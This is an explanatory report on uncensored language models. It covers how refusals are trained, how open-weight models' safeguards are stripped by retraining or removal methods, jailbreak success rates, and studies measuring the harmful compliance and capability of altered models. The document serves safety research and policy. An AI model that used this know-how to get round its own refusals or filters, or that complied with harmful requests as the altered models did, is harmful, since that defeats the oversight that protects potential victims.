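# Uncensored language models: the risks of missing safeguards and the uses that justify them

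## What an uncensored language model is

An uncensored language model is an AI model that answers requests ordinary chatbots refuse. Language models are the programs behind ChatGPT, Claude and similar services, and they produce text by predicting what should come next. Companies train them to refuse when, say, a user asks how to make explosives at home. An uncensored model rarely or never refuses. Usually someone removed the refusals after the model's release, though some models never had them. People mostly run these models on their own computers, where no company can see what they ask.

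The term "uncensored" is loaded because it implies that a refusal is a kind of censorship. Early advocates of these models held that view, but even people who disagree with them now use the term.

### How a chatbot comes to refuse

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the science by more than 100 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, describes the usual stages of training a model. During pretraining, developers feed the model billions or trillions of examples, which for a language model means text from all over the internet. Each time the model gets something wrong, an algorithm adjusts its weights, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. Pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. It produces a base model, which contains much of what people have written about chemistry, computer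 security, fraud and many other subjects, but which has not yet been trained to refuse requests.

Post-training comes next, and needs less computing power but a lot of human labour. Developers train the model on sample conversations. They also have people rate its answers, then adjust the weights to make well-rated answers more likely, which is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Safety training applies both methods to harmful requests, using sample answers that politely decline and raters who prefer refusals. In May 2026 NPR's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* described "legions of workers" who teach commercial models when and how to refuse.

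Safety training of this kind leaves most of the knowledge in place. To remove it, a developer has to filter it out of the pretraining data. *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) treats filtering as a separate strategy with its own problems. Filtering seems to work better against complex abilities, such as helping to develop a weapon, than against simple ones like writing abuse, and pretraining datasets are so large that some harmful material will get through. So most developers also rely on refusals, and a model that refuses to answer may well have the answer in its weights.

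The order of these stages can vary. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) reports experiments that introduced safety measures during pretraining. Models that received them earlier were better at complying with harmless requests.

That last finding matters because models answer some harmful requests and refuse some harmless ones (over-refusal). This happens partly because the model can judge a request only by its words. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of a question about weaknesses in national plans for responding to a biological attack, which could come from a civil servant or an attacker.

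### The safeguards outside the model

A company that offers a chatbot through its website or app can add safeguards outside the model. It can filter requests before they reach the model and answers before they reach the user, and it can monitor accounts for signs of misuse and close those that break the rules. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* rates such filters as very effective against accidental harm and misuse, though they require extra computing power and some attacks get past them. Account monitoring also misses some forms of misuse and can interfere with legitimate safety research. Developers combine these measures because each one can fail, and a filter may still block a harmful request that the model doesn't refuse.

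Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 shows how much of a model's safeguarding can sit outside its weights. The two products have identical weights. Fable 5.1 is open to everyone and has additional safeguards that block high-risk tasks in fields such as biology and cybersecurity. Mythos 5.1 relaxes some of them for people and organisations that Anthropic has vetted. This kind of scheme, in which the provider checks who users are and what they want before lowering refusals for them, is called trusted access. *Behold Mythos!*, a news item on the previous generation, reports that the blocking there relies on classifiers, programs that sort text into categories, to flag prompts about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and a few other subjects. Anthropic concedes that its classifiers will also stop some benign work.

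Mythos 5.1 is still not an uncensored model. In Anthropic's tests, it refused malicious coding and computer-use requests about as often as other recent Claude models. This refusal behavior is in the model's weights, and both products have it.

These safeguards depend on the company keeping the weights. Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini have closed weights, so users send requests to a server and get answers back. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the weights, run them and alter them. Good reasons to publish weights include research, low cost and letting users keep sensitive data on their own machines. But the download contains only the model, without the company's filters or account monitoring, and there is no account to close. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising an *MIT Technology Review* article, makes the same contrast and adds that nobody can revoke access to a downloaded copy. Hosting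 sites can take a model down, which deters casual users, but copies survive elsewhere. The developer can release a fix but, unlike a closed provider, cannot make users of old copies adopt it.

A downloaded model keeps the safeguards its developer built into the weights, which are the trained refusals and any gaps in knowledge left by filtering the training data. A business that builds a product on an open-weight model can add its own filters, but a person who wants harmful answers won't. The trained refusals are then the main obstacle left, and that person can edit the weights that contain them.

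This matters more because open-weight models are capable. In February 2026 the *International AI Safety Report 2026* put them less than a year behind the best closed models, and by October *MIT Technology Review* described the gap as only a few months.

### What it is not

People confuse uncensored models with several other kinds of model, including base models. A base model has no trained refusals either, but it makes a poor assistant, even for harmful requests, because it hasn't learned to follow instructions. Given a question, it may carry on with more questions. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) graded models' answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, with high scores for answers that complied specifically and convincingly. Before any tampering, one base model scored 0.31 and its instruction-trained version scored 0.64. The paper says this is probably because the base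 model has trouble following instructions. A useful uncensored model therefore keeps its training as an assistant and loses only the refusals.

A helpful-only model fits that description almost exactly. Developers keep such versions for testing, since a model that refuses to answer reveals little about what it could do if its safeguards failed. Anthropic describes its own as a version without any safeguards that exists during training, and it lets some outside evaluators test models without the harmlessness training. A helpful-only model may behave much like an uncensored one; the difference is that only the developer and the testers it picks have access to it. If the weights leaked, there would be one more uncensored model outside the developer's control, possibly a very capable one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* identified no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights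 as of December 2025.

An uncensored model differs from an ordinary chatbot that a user has jailbroken, or tricked with a cleverly worded prompt. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025) distinguishes the two by whether the model's weights have changed. A jailbreak leaves the weights as they were, so its effect ends with the conversation. It also takes some skill to devise, and the provider may notice and block it. The change to an uncensored model is permanent, and people can use the model without any skill and share it as a file.

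Jailbreaks are common, though, so an uncensored model should be compared with a chatbot whose safeguards sometimes fail. Bengio and colleagues cite a project that collected over 60,000 successful attacks on models' safeguards from volunteers and other contributors, and report that attackers who get ten tries still succeed about half the time.

### How well refusals hold

Undoing a model's safety training costs very little compared with building the model. Hossain and colleagues, a team led from the University of Waterloo in Canada and FAR.AI, an AI security research non-profit, ran the broadest test of this so far. They tried nine kinds of alteration on 21 open-weight models, five of which had extra defences against tampering. Every model's safeguards failed against at least one kind of alteration.

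A damaged model may stop refusing simply because it no longer does anything well, which would prove little. So the researchers only counted alterations that lowered a model's score on a general test of knowledge and reasoning by no more than a tenth. (When they dropped this condition, one model fell from 59% on that test to 18%.) Even with the condition, the worst score for harmful answers was above 0.74 for every model, and between 0.86 and 0.90 for the undefended models with seven or eight billion parameters (weights).

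The added defences did little. One lowered the worst score by 0.12, but the model with that defence scored only about 0.18 on the general test before any attack, compared with 0.45 for the undefended original. Ordinary retraining on harmless material also weakened refusals somewhat, so a company that adapts a model for its own business can make it less likely to refuse harmful requests without meaning to.

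None of the 21 models in the study had more than eight billion parameters, and the strongest open-weight models are far bigger, although the University of Waterloo's announcement, *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models*, calls the tested models "leading". In early trials, the team also tampered with two larger models, with 32 and 70 billion parameters, which then scored between 0.86 and 0.93. Size did not protect those models, but two is a small sample. The study also excluded models whose developers had filtered the training data, an approach that may hold up better. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites research in which filtering resisted harmful retraining ten times more effectively than defences added afterwards, at some risk to useful abilities. The study's 0-to-1 scale grades how convincing an answer looks and does not measure whether it would work or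 whether anyone would act on it.

### Where the name comes from

The uncensored movement took shape in 2023. Its founding essay, Eric Hartford's *Uncensored Models*, must date from after 8 May of that year, because it links to an article published that day. 404 Media's *Andreessen Horowitz Funds Uncensored AI* describes Hartford as a former Microsoft software engineer. Many open models of the time had learned from answers written by ChatGPT, and so had picked up its refusals. Hartford objected that they had also picked up one American company's values, and argued that people of other persuasions, novelists and the owners of the computers running the models should be able to choose otherwise. The essay does, though, call it "unarguably a good thing" for popular public chatbots to resist dangerous questions. Hartford also asked GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, for a rebuttal, which stressed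 the risk of misuse. Hartford published it in *GPT-4's Rebuttal to Uncensored Models* and declared the original argument stronger.

### The case for confinement

A middle position between a ban and free circulation is that uncensored models have real uses but should be run only by experienced operators in controlled settings. Some of the people NPR interviewed partly support this view. Noam Schwartz, who runs the AI security company Alice, named cybersecurity research and catching "bad actors" as legitimate uses. Samuel Hunter, a scientist at a US counterterrorism research centre, said police might use an altered model to simulate terrorist attacks. None of these uses requires making the models available to everyone. A developer of software that removes refusals disagreed with restricting access, telling NPR that keeping unrestricted models for the powerful would entrench their power.

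Whether the middle position is right depends on three questions, and the evidence for each is of a different kind.

The relevant measure of an uncensored model's harm is its marginal risk, the harm it adds beyond what people could do with the best alternative available to them. A harmful answer does not necessarily lead to real-world harm, and a determined person may get the same help from a search engine, a book or a jailbroken chatbot. Marginal risk is hard to estimate, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that increases too small to worry about individually can add up over many releases.

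To justify an uncensored model, a use must be legitimate and also need a model without refusals. When an ordinary chatbot turns away a security researcher, trusted access might serve the researcher as well as an uncensored model would, and the case for the uncensored model is then weaker.

Anthropic can decide who uses Mythos 5.1 because the weights never leave its control. Nobody can do this for a model whose weights strangers have already copied. Sokhansanj found 8,608 online repositories whose labels suggested models with weakened or missing safeguards. A rule that only specialists may use uncensored models could be sensible in principle, but it might restrict only the people who were inclined to follow it.

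## What changes in a model when its refusals are removed

Safety training leaves most of a model's knowledge in its weights, and so does removing the refusals afterwards. Both change how much of that knowledge the model will give out.

FAR.AI's *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) reports tests on six models from Llama 3, Meta's family of open-weight models with between one billion and 405 billion parameters. The team gave each model a multiple-choice test on hazardous biology before and after removing its refusals, and no score moved by more than one percentage point. But four of the six models, which had complied with 3% or less of requests about biological weapons, now complied with between 58% and 98%, depending on the model and how the team altered it.

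A developer who tests only the released version learns how well its refusals work, but much less about the capabilities in its weights. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) concludes that a worst-case assessment of an open-weight model has to cover the harm the model could do after malicious retraining. Dombrowski and colleagues reviewed what Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek had published about their models and found no sign that any of the three tested this way.

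### The safety gap

Dombrowski and colleagues wanted to measure how much dangerous capability a model's refusals suppress. They define a model's effective dangerous capability as its capacity to give accurate, usable instructions in response to harmful requests. The safety gap is the difference in that capability between a model with its safeguards and the same model without them.

The direct way to measure it would be to ask realistic dangerous questions and have experts check the answers. The team knew of no such test, and publishing one could itself help an attacker. So they multiplied two safer measurements:

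effective dangerous capability = accuracy × compliance rate

safety gap = effective dangerous capability after removal − effective dangerous capability before removal

The team measured accuracy on the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, a set of nearly 4,000 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. The questions are harmless in themselves, so models seldom refuse them. The team also scored the model on whichever of the four answer letters it gave the highest probability, so a refusal could not lower the score. The team measured the compliance rate on open-ended questions that are plainly dangerous, 283 of them about biological weapons. A language model wrote these questions, and another judged whether each response complied.

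The two numbers are multiplied because a model needs both to be dangerous. An expert model that refuses everything scores zero.

Removing refusals increases effective dangerous capability more in a model that knows more. This capability is the model's accuracy multiplied by its compliance rate. In rounded figures, a large Llama model answers 85% of the biology questions correctly and a small one answers 55%. If compliance rises from 5% to 95% in both and accuracy stays the same, effective dangerous capability rises by about 0.77 in the large model (from 0.04 to 0.81) and by about 0.50 in the small one (from 0.03 to 0.52).

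The measured figures are less tidy. The table gives the biology results for the only deliberate removal method that the team applied to every model size, including those in Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 family. The last two columns are calculated from the paper's accuracy and compliance figures, then rounded.

| Model (parameters) | Accuracy, before → after | Compliance, before → after | Effective dangerous capability, before → after | Safety gap |
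|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 (1 billion) | 57% → 57% | 2% → 58% | 0.01 → 0.33 | 0.32 |
| Llama 3.2 (3 billion) | 66% → 67% | 3% → 70% | 0.02 → 0.47 | 0.45 |
| Llama 3.1 (8 billion) | 73% → 73% | 0% → 73% | 0.00 → 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Llama 3.3 (70 billion) | 82% → 82% | 18% → 78% | 0.15 → 0.64 | 0.49 |
| Llama 3.1 (405 billion) | 85% → 85% | 3% → 80% | 0.03 → 0.68 | 0.65 |
| Qwen 2.5 (0.5 billion) | 51% → 45% | 74% → 51% | 0.38 → 0.23 | −0.15 |
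| Qwen 2.5 (1.5 billion) | 67% → 67% | 75% → 79% | 0.50 → 0.53 | 0.03 |
| Qwen 2.5 (7 billion) | 75% → 75% | 43% → 98% | 0.32 → 0.74 | 0.41 |
| Qwen 2.5 (32 billion) | 81% → 82% | 20% → 95% | 0.16 → 0.78 | 0.62 |
| Qwen 2.5 (72 billion) | 84% → 84% | 21% → 92% | 0.18 → 0.77 | 0.60 |

The gap is roughly twice as large in the largest Llama as in the smallest. Knowledge explains only part of that difference. The largest model's accuracy is about 50% higher, but the increase in its compliance is also more than a third larger, because the smallest model still refused many requests after the alteration.

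The gap shrinks at 70 billion parameters because that model already answered 18% of the dangerous questions as released. An earlier 70-billion-parameter version answered 39%, and its gap was only 0.34. The smallest Qwen has a negative gap because it already answered most of the questions and the alteration made it worse at everything.

The safety gap measures how much a model's refusals were achieving, so a small gap can mean that they never worked. The value after the refusals are removed is a better guide to how dangerous an altered copy might be. By that measure, the 70-billion-parameter Llama is more dangerous than the 8-billion-parameter one (0.64 against 0.53), although its gap is smaller.

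How the gap changes with model size also depends on how the refusals are removed. With another method, the Llama gap peaked at 0.73 in the 8-billion-parameter model and fell to 0.66 in the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3. The team could not make a good 405-billion-parameter version with that method. Larger models generally have larger gaps in the two families, but both families have exceptions.

### How far to trust the estimate

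Each question has four options, so guessing gets 25% right, and a model that knew nothing and complied with everything would score 0.25 for effective dangerous capability. The usual correction for guessing subtracts 25 points and rescales what remains, which turns 57% into 43% and 85% into 80%. This reduces the gap from 0.32 to 0.24 for the smallest Llama and from 0.65 to 0.62 for the largest, so the gap grows more steeply with model size.

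Multiplying the two numbers also assumes that a model is as reliable on a dangerous open-ended question as on a harmless exam question. Dombrowski and colleagues acknowledge that their estimate is too high if the model is less reliable on the dangerous question, and their results give some reason to think it is. They asked the models 100 trivia questions that required a written answer and had another model grade the answers. The altered Llama models in the table scored between 5 and 23 points lower than the originals, with the smallest loss in the largest model. This damage did not show up in the multiple-choice scores. The other removal method changed the trivia scores by at most two points.

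Compliance is also hard to score. Hossain and colleagues compared their main measure of harmfulness with three others, including FAR.AI's set of dangerous questions. Changes in the scores after tampering were only moderately correlated, at 0.54 to 0.71 (1 would be perfect agreement).

Even when an altered model doesn't refuse, its answer isn't always harmful. Young (2026) used one automatic judge to find refusals and another to find harmful answers. In the main part of the study, the second judge rated about 75% of the altered models' non-refusals as harmful. The rest were presumably evasive, useless or harmless. No human checked a sample of the verdicts, so the judges' error rate is unknown.

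How often a model complies before its refusals are removed depends on the subject. *Unpredictable Safety* (2026) found that compliance in unaltered open-weight models ranged from 0% to 100% depending on the model and the subject. The increase in compliance on biology requests after removal may therefore be of little use in predicting the increase on fraud requests.

### Knowing and doing

The estimator's largest weakness is that it measures knowledge, while a person who wants to cause harm usually needs help with a task. OpenAI's tests on gpt-oss, the open-weight model it released in August 2025, show the difference better. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) tried to make the model as dangerous as they could before its release. They first trained it to stop refusing, and its refusals of unsafe requests fell to nearly 0%. The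 model kept its scores on general tests, such as one of graduate-level science.

They then trained the model in biology with web browsing and specialist data, which is more than the makers of uncensored models usually do. They assumed an attacker with expertise and a computing budget in the millions of dollars.

On a test of open-ended questions about biological threats, the released model scored 0.0 because it refused to answer. The fully retrained version scored above human experts. Wallace and colleagues attribute the improvement to both the missing refusals and the new training. But the retrained model fell well short of experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, even though the team had built a training set for that skill. Someone trying to make a pathogen would run into mistakes of this kind, so a high score on written answers can overstate how much a model would help in practice.

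The same study suggests that removing only part of the material on a subject from pretraining may do little to reduce a model's knowledge of it. OpenAI had cut several biology datasets roughly in half for gpt-oss but not for o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability. Once the team had removed both models' refusals, the two performed about equally well on biology.

By 2026, government testers were measuring whether models could complete harmful tasks. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, tested how well the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K3 could turn software flaws into working attacks. For comparison, it tested closed American models with their outer safeguards switched off, because refusals would have hidden what those models could do. In British government tests, Kimi K3 completed a full simulated attack on a company network in one of ten attempts, according to The Decoder's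 *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Forkast, a news site, reported that Kimi K3's own safeguards did not stop it from trying. Its safety gap on this kind of task would be small because there was little refusal to remove, so a small gap does not show that a model is safe.

### Newer models

Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 date from 2024, and newer models have had different safety training. Young's study, from November 2026, covers ten open-weight models, the newest released that August. Young made 42 altered versions and tested them on 972 harmful requests. The original models had refused between 56% and 90% of these requests, while the altered versions refused from under 1% to 90%.

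Much of that range came from the choice of method. In one 2026 model, refusals fell from 89% to 0.6% with one method and did not fall at all with another. Newer models were not consistently harder to alter than older ones. Chance also affected the results. When Young repeated the procedure on two small models with a different random starting point, refusal rates typically shifted by 9 percentage points, and once by 25.

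These leftover refusals reflect the limited effort spent more than any real resistance. Young allowed each attempt a fixed amount of searching and limited how far the altered model could drift from the original. Young also tested eight altered versions of some of the same models that other people had already published. Four of them refused less than the best version from the study, in one case 1.4% against 14%, and their average scores on ordinary tests stayed within a point of the originals'.

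Removing refusals usually did little damage to a model's abilities. Across five tests of knowledge, mathematics, programming and following instructions, the average change in the 42 versions ran from a loss of 4.2 points to a gain of 0.9. *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?* (2026) includes a similar check on six models with 8 to 32 billion parameters, whose general-knowledge scores moved by at most 2.1 points.

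Removing refusals can still badly damage a model. Young adjusted one of the methods to remove more refusals from four of the models, which worked, but one model then lost 21 points on average and 53 on a programming test. Hossain and colleagues found a related trade-off. When they let tampering lower a model's general test score by up to a fifth instead of a tenth, its answers to harmful requests became even more harmful. People who alter models can often choose between a copy that refuses almost nothing and one that works as well as the original, and sometimes a single copy does both.

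Removing a model's refusals also helps legitimate users, because the model then refuses fewer harmless requests that sound dangerous. Over-refusal on 350 harmless requests fell significantly in 41 of Young's 42 altered versions, and in the remaining version the alteration had failed.

### What six altered models could do

Most of these studies measure refusals and general ability. In *Understanding the Effects of Safety Unalignment on Large Language Models* (April 2026), Halloran also tested whether altered models were good at harmful work and whether they were still truthful. Halloran, who works at the US defence contractor Leidos, altered six models with 4 to 14 billion parameters, each with two methods (A and B). Three were ordinary chat models and three were reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer.

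Both methods reduced refusals but did not eliminate them. Before alteration, the chat models refused between 81% and 99% of a standard set of harmful requests. Method A lowered their refusal rates by 62% on average and method B by 74%. The unaltered reasoning models refused less often, as little as 39% of the time, and their rates also fell less, by an average of 45% with method A and 29% with method B. Each method worked better than the other on three of the six models. After alteration, refusal rates ranged from 10% to 71%, so some of these "uncensored" models still refused more than some unaltered ones.

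Judged by refusals alone, the two methods look about equally effective. They produced very different models.

Halloran tested whether the altered models could act on a harmful request by having them attack other chatbots. Each model had 200 harmful goals and up to 20 attempts per goal to trick a target chatbot into helping. There were two targets, which made 12 pairings of attacker and target. Models altered with method B succeeded more often than their originals in every pairing, by about 11 percentage points on average. Models altered with method A succeeded less often than their originals in six of the 12. Against one target, one reasoning model succeeded on 67.5% of the goals before alteration, 77.5% after method B and 49.5% after method A.

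However, the original models still succeeded on 37% to 75% of the goals with their refusals in place. Another weakness is that Halloran scored the attacks with a model that was also one of the two targets. The pattern was similar for help with cyberattacks, where method B raised every model's score and method A lowered three of them. One unaltered model refused 98% of the general harmful requests but gave useful help with 98% of the cyberattack requests, which is another reason to distrust any single figure for how safe a model is.

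Method A reduced truthfulness far more than method B did. Halloran had the models answer questions that invite common misconceptions and summarise long city council discussions. Method A raised the rate of false answers by an average of 9 percentage points and the share of summaries with factual errors by 41. In the worst case, the share of a model's summaries with errors rose from 55% to 97%. Method B raised the rate of false answers by about 4 points and slightly reduced the errors in the summaries.

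Method A also did more damage to general ability, lowering the models' scores by an average of 13.4% across seven tests of reasoning, knowledge and instruction following, compared with 2.2% for method B. Scores fell most on instruction following, where one chat model dropped from 80% to 31% after method A but stayed at 80% after method B.

Method A need not be so destructive. Halloran used a version that earlier researchers had designed to evade a closed provider's checks, which someone who already has the weights doesn't face. Hossain and colleagues used related methods without that constraint and kept the loss of general ability within a tenth. Halloran's results are better read as a warning about clumsy alterations than as evidence that the whole class of methods ruins models.

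A person who downloads an altered model usually can't tell how carefully someone made it. A badly altered copy answers readily but is often wrong, which makes it less useful to a criminal, but also to a novelist or a security researcher. Its errors could endanger someone asking about drug doses, even if nobody intends harm. A well-altered copy is close to the original in quality and retains its dangerous knowledge.

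Halloran also tried to repair the models altered with method B by training them further on ordinary, harmless instructions. This partly restored refusals in the chat models, and one reasoning model ended up refusing more than its original had. Success at attacking other chatbots fell by more than a third on average, but help with cyberattacks fell in half the models and rose in the other half. Dombrowski and colleagues had found that harmless retraining weakened the safeguards of models that still had them, raising the 8-billion-parameter Llama's compliance on biological weapons from 0% to at least 74%. The effect of further training evidently depends on the material and on the state of the model. People who sought out a model without refusals also have little reason to retrain it to restore them.

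## Which harmful content appears, and how often

The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026), on a family of open-weight models from Google, lists some of the content that Google tries to prevent. The list includes material on the sexual abuse of children, sexually explicit content, and "dangerous content" such as the promotion of suicide or instructions that could lead to real-world harm.

Lists of harmful content mix two kinds. Inappropriate content, such as hate, abuse, sexual material and disinformation, does harm when someone reads it. Dangerous content helps someone cause harm, for example by defrauding people, writing malware, building a weapon or injuring themselves. Some outputs are both, such as a phishing email, which is deceptive and also a tool for fraud.

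A racist leaflet puts the people it targets at risk, since whoever asked for it presumably wants it, but when someone asks how to hurt themselves, the person asking is at risk. Most tests don't check whether the output is accurate, which matters when content has to be accurate to do harm.

| Content | Who is mainly at risk | Does it have to be accurate? |
|---|---|---|
| Hate and abuse | The people it targets, and users who didn't expect it | No |
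| Sexual material | Children who use the model, and real people it depicts | No |
| Disinformation | Its readers, including a user who believes it | No |
| Help with fraud | The victims | It only has to convince |
| Malware | Owners of the computers it attacks | Yes, the code has to run |
| Help with weapons | The intended victims, and a user who follows a faulty recipe | Mostly |
| Help with self-harm | The user | Instructions yes, encouragement no |

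Ordinary chatbots can put users at risk too. *Online Harms AI Audit* (Steel, Owen and Bridgman, 2026) tested four popular ones on the harms that Canada's online safety law addresses. Google's Gemini app completed an overdose case file for a fictional 14-year-old in two of six attempts, while Anthropic's Claude refused every version of the self-harm requests.

### The main compliance test

Most researchers in this field alter the models themselves, but Sokhansanj's *Uncensored AI in the Wild* tested 20 altered models that other people had published, along with five unaltered ones for comparison. The 20 came from several model families, including Llama, Qwen and Mistral, but none was based on Google's Gemma. The selection favoured large, recent models that could run on a high-end home computer, so it was not a random sample of what people use.

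DeepSeek's R1 model drafted the prompts and Sokhansanj edited them by hand. Sokhansanj avoided the standard test sets because people who remove refusals may have used those same questions to do it, which would inflate the scores. The paper gives the number of prompts as 50, though its appendix lists 49:

- 12 are general, including requests for drug-making instructions, sexist claims and Holocaust denial.
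- 14 concern conduct that EU law restricts, such as designing a social scoring system or screening out female job candidates.
- 23 concern Chinese rules, and range from fake reviews of a banned health product to a poem in favour of Taiwan's sovereignty.

Three of the general prompts contain a simple jailbreak. The rest are plain requests.

OpenAI's GPT-5 sorted each answer into one of six categories, and Sokhansanj counted an answer as compliant if it complied in part or in full. Nonsense and technical errors, about 3% of the altered models' answers, counted as refusals. To choose a model for this task, Sokhansanj labelled 300 randomly chosen answers by hand and compared the labels with those of five candidate models. GPT-5's labels matched Sokhansanj's on whether an answer complied 99.7% of the time, compared with 68.3% for the worst candidate. Since only one person labelled the answers,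 the check can't show whether other people would judge compliance the same way.

On average, the altered models complied with 80.0% of the prompts and the unaltered ones with 19.2%. The most compliant altered model answered nearly every prompt in full.

Model size made no consistent difference to compliance. Some altered models with 14 billion parameters complied at least as often as one with 70 billion. Someone with a good gaming computer can therefore run a model that complies about as often as a much larger one, though its answers will usually be less accurate, judging by the scores that Dombrowski and colleagues measured.

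Compliance rose for every type of request, but by different amounts. For harmful instructions, it rose from almost zero to more than 75%. But that category contains only three prompts, so a different three could have given a different figure. The prompts ask for help making an illegal drug, manipulating someone into self-harm and phishing older people.

Requests for biased content showed the smallest increase. Sokhansanj suggests that people who alter models may not prioritize such content. The models may also have often answered these prompts by disputing the premise, which a model can do without refusing. Removing a model's refusals wouldn't necessarily stop it from giving such answers.

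### How to read the 80%

The 80% figure applies only to prompts meant to provoke harmful answers. In everyday use, the share of harmful answers depends on what people ask, and someone who uses an uncensored model to edit a novel or fix a spreadsheet may never see one.

The prompts also cover the two kinds of content unevenly. None of the 49 is a request for sexual material, malware or a weapon, although two are for help breaking into government databases. At least five prompts on Chinese rules are for political speech or organising that is lawful in many other countries, and a model that wrote the poem about Taiwan would count as compliant. Milder prompts like these may have raised the average. The altered models based on DeepSeek's, for example, complied with 80% of the EU prompts and 74% of the Chinese ones, but 50% of the general ones.

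The 19.2% for unaltered models is even less certain, because it comes from only five models, one of which complied with 39% of the prompts. The other four averaged about 14%. *Quad-State Safety Evaluation of Open-Weight Large Language Models on Non-Canonical Inputs* (2026) reports that five unaltered open-weight models, given the same 300 requests, had harmful compliance rates ranging from under 1% to 91%. With five different unaltered models, Sokhansanj might have found a much larger gap between altered and unaltered models, or hardly any.

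It is fairer to compare each altered model with its own original. *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis* (2026) includes one such comparison, using 20 harmful prompts. The original complied with one (5%) and the altered version with all 20. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Guardrails Under Test* describes a July 2026 pilot by the organisation Tech Against Terrorism, in which two altered models complied with 89% and 100% of requests for help with terrorism. These samples are small, but they suggest that Sokhansanj's average is not unusually high.

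### Complying and answering correctly

Inappropriate content can do harm as soon as a model complies, since a fake news article only has to sound plausible. The harm from dangerous content depends largely on whether the answer is correct, which Sokhansanj didn't score. Partial answers also count as compliance, so a vague paragraph about drug-making would count the same as a working recipe. One of the EU prompts asks the model to explain how it processes health data without consent, and any detailed answer would probably be made up.

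Deciding whether an answer is harmful is hard to automate. Young ran two classifiers on the answers that 42 altered models gave when they didn't refuse. Depending on the model, one classifier labelled 48% to 89% of those answers harmful, and the other labelled 16% to 76% harmful.

Many answers are neither a clean refusal nor full cooperation, so *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) uses three labels: refusal, safe compliance and unsafe compliance. Safe compliance includes answers that correct a harmful premise, such as a reply explaining why the claim behind a racist question is false.

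A model can also object and then answer anyway. In the Tech Against Terrorism pilot of 27 models, nearly all of them unaltered, 57% of responses were full refusals, but another 15% opened with a warning and then supplied the content. Golberg (2026) describes something similar in *Test d’une IA non censurée*, an October article for the French technology site Clubic. Golberg installed an uncensored model on a computer and found that it answered dangerous questions with disconcerting ease, sometimes after a refusal that was a mere formality. One journalist's session with one model can't show how common this is, but it does show why a test that only looks for phrases like "I can't help with that" will overestimate how often a model refuses.

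Some tests also try to judge the quality of answers. Tech Against Terrorism compared the models' answers with what a competent person could find by searching the web for a similar time. The Combating Terrorism Center article reports that nine of the 27 models produced instructions, including for explosives, that the testers judged usable and technically accurate. It doesn't score the quality of the two altered models' answers separately, so it is unclear whether those models were more useful to a terrorist or only more willing to answer. Adam Hadley, who runs the organisation and wrote the article, argues that tests should score willingness and usefulness separately, because a model that complies but answers badly fails in a different way from one that reliably refuses, and needs a different remedy.

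### Open models that nobody has altered

People can get harmful content from open-weight models without removing their safeguards. The Anti-Defamation League (ADL), a US organisation that campaigns against antisemitism, tested 17 of these models in September 2025 (Jewish Insider, *ADL study finds leading AI models generate extremist content after antisemitic prompts*, 2025). The models named in ADL's *The Safety Divide* are standard releases from companies such as Google, Microsoft and Meta, and the report mentions no changes to them. The results are therefore a baseline for how open-weight models behave with their trained refusals in place.

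ADL wrote ten prompts and ran each one ten times on each model. A prompt about untraceable guns and silencers produced harmful content 68% of the time. A request for the addresses of synagogues in an Ohio city and the nearest gun shops did so 44% of the time, and a request for Holocaust denial did so 14% of the time. No model refused a prompt based on a conspiracy theory about Jews.

Most of the addresses were wrong, including nearly all of those from Google's Gemma 3. ADL's main concern is that the models answered at all, which is reasonable for a safety test, because a more accurate model might comply just as often and give correct addresses. But the 44% measures only how often the models complied, and few of those answers would have led an attacker to the right building.

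The scoring is a bigger weakness. ADL's software searched the answers for words such as "weapon", "suicide" and "racist", which harmless answers can also contain. An answer that calls a request racist uses one of these words, and an answer about guns may well mention weapons whatever advice it gives. ADL says that people also reviewed the answers, but accepts that some may be misclassified.

ADL combined refusals, evasive answers and harmful content into a "guardrail score", in which Microsoft's Phi-4 got 84 out of 100 and Gemma 3 came last with 57. One of OpenAI's open-weight models scored 99 because it refused almost everything, so ADL left it out of most of the results. Among OpenAI's closed models, GPT-5 scored lower than the older GPT-4o. Harmful content appeared in 26% of GPT-5's answers and none of GPT-4o's. ADL thinks this may be partly because OpenAI designed GPT-5 to give a safe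 partial answer where GPT-4o would have refused.

The wording of the prompts also affected the results. JTA's *ADL says bots can be tricked into antisemitism* (2025) points out that some of ADL's prompts were long and contrived. In one, the user claims that a grandmother will die unless the model explains an antisemitic stereotype. Such prompts test how well refusals hold up under pressure, whereas Sokhansanj's were mostly plain requests, so ADL's 14% or 44% can't be compared directly with the 80%.

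Closed chatbots fail in similar ways. JNS's *‘Early enough’ to stop artificial intelligence from having social media’s Jew-hatred problem* describes a separate ADL study of six mainstream models, which found gaps in how they responded to antisemitic and extremist content across more than 25,000 chats. When Steel and colleagues kept pressing chatbots over several turns, about one attempt in three ended in harmful content. The rate was 67% for Gemini's website but 5% for Meta AI, which has a classifier that blocks harmful requests before the model responds.

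ADL's ranking is also out of date. Google reports in the *Gemma 4 Technical Report* that Gemma 4 improved on earlier Gemma models in every category of content safety when tested without outside filters.

### Harm that nobody asked for

All of these tests start from a harmful or at least provocative request, so they can't show whether an uncensored model would also produce hateful or dangerous content in an ordinary conversation.

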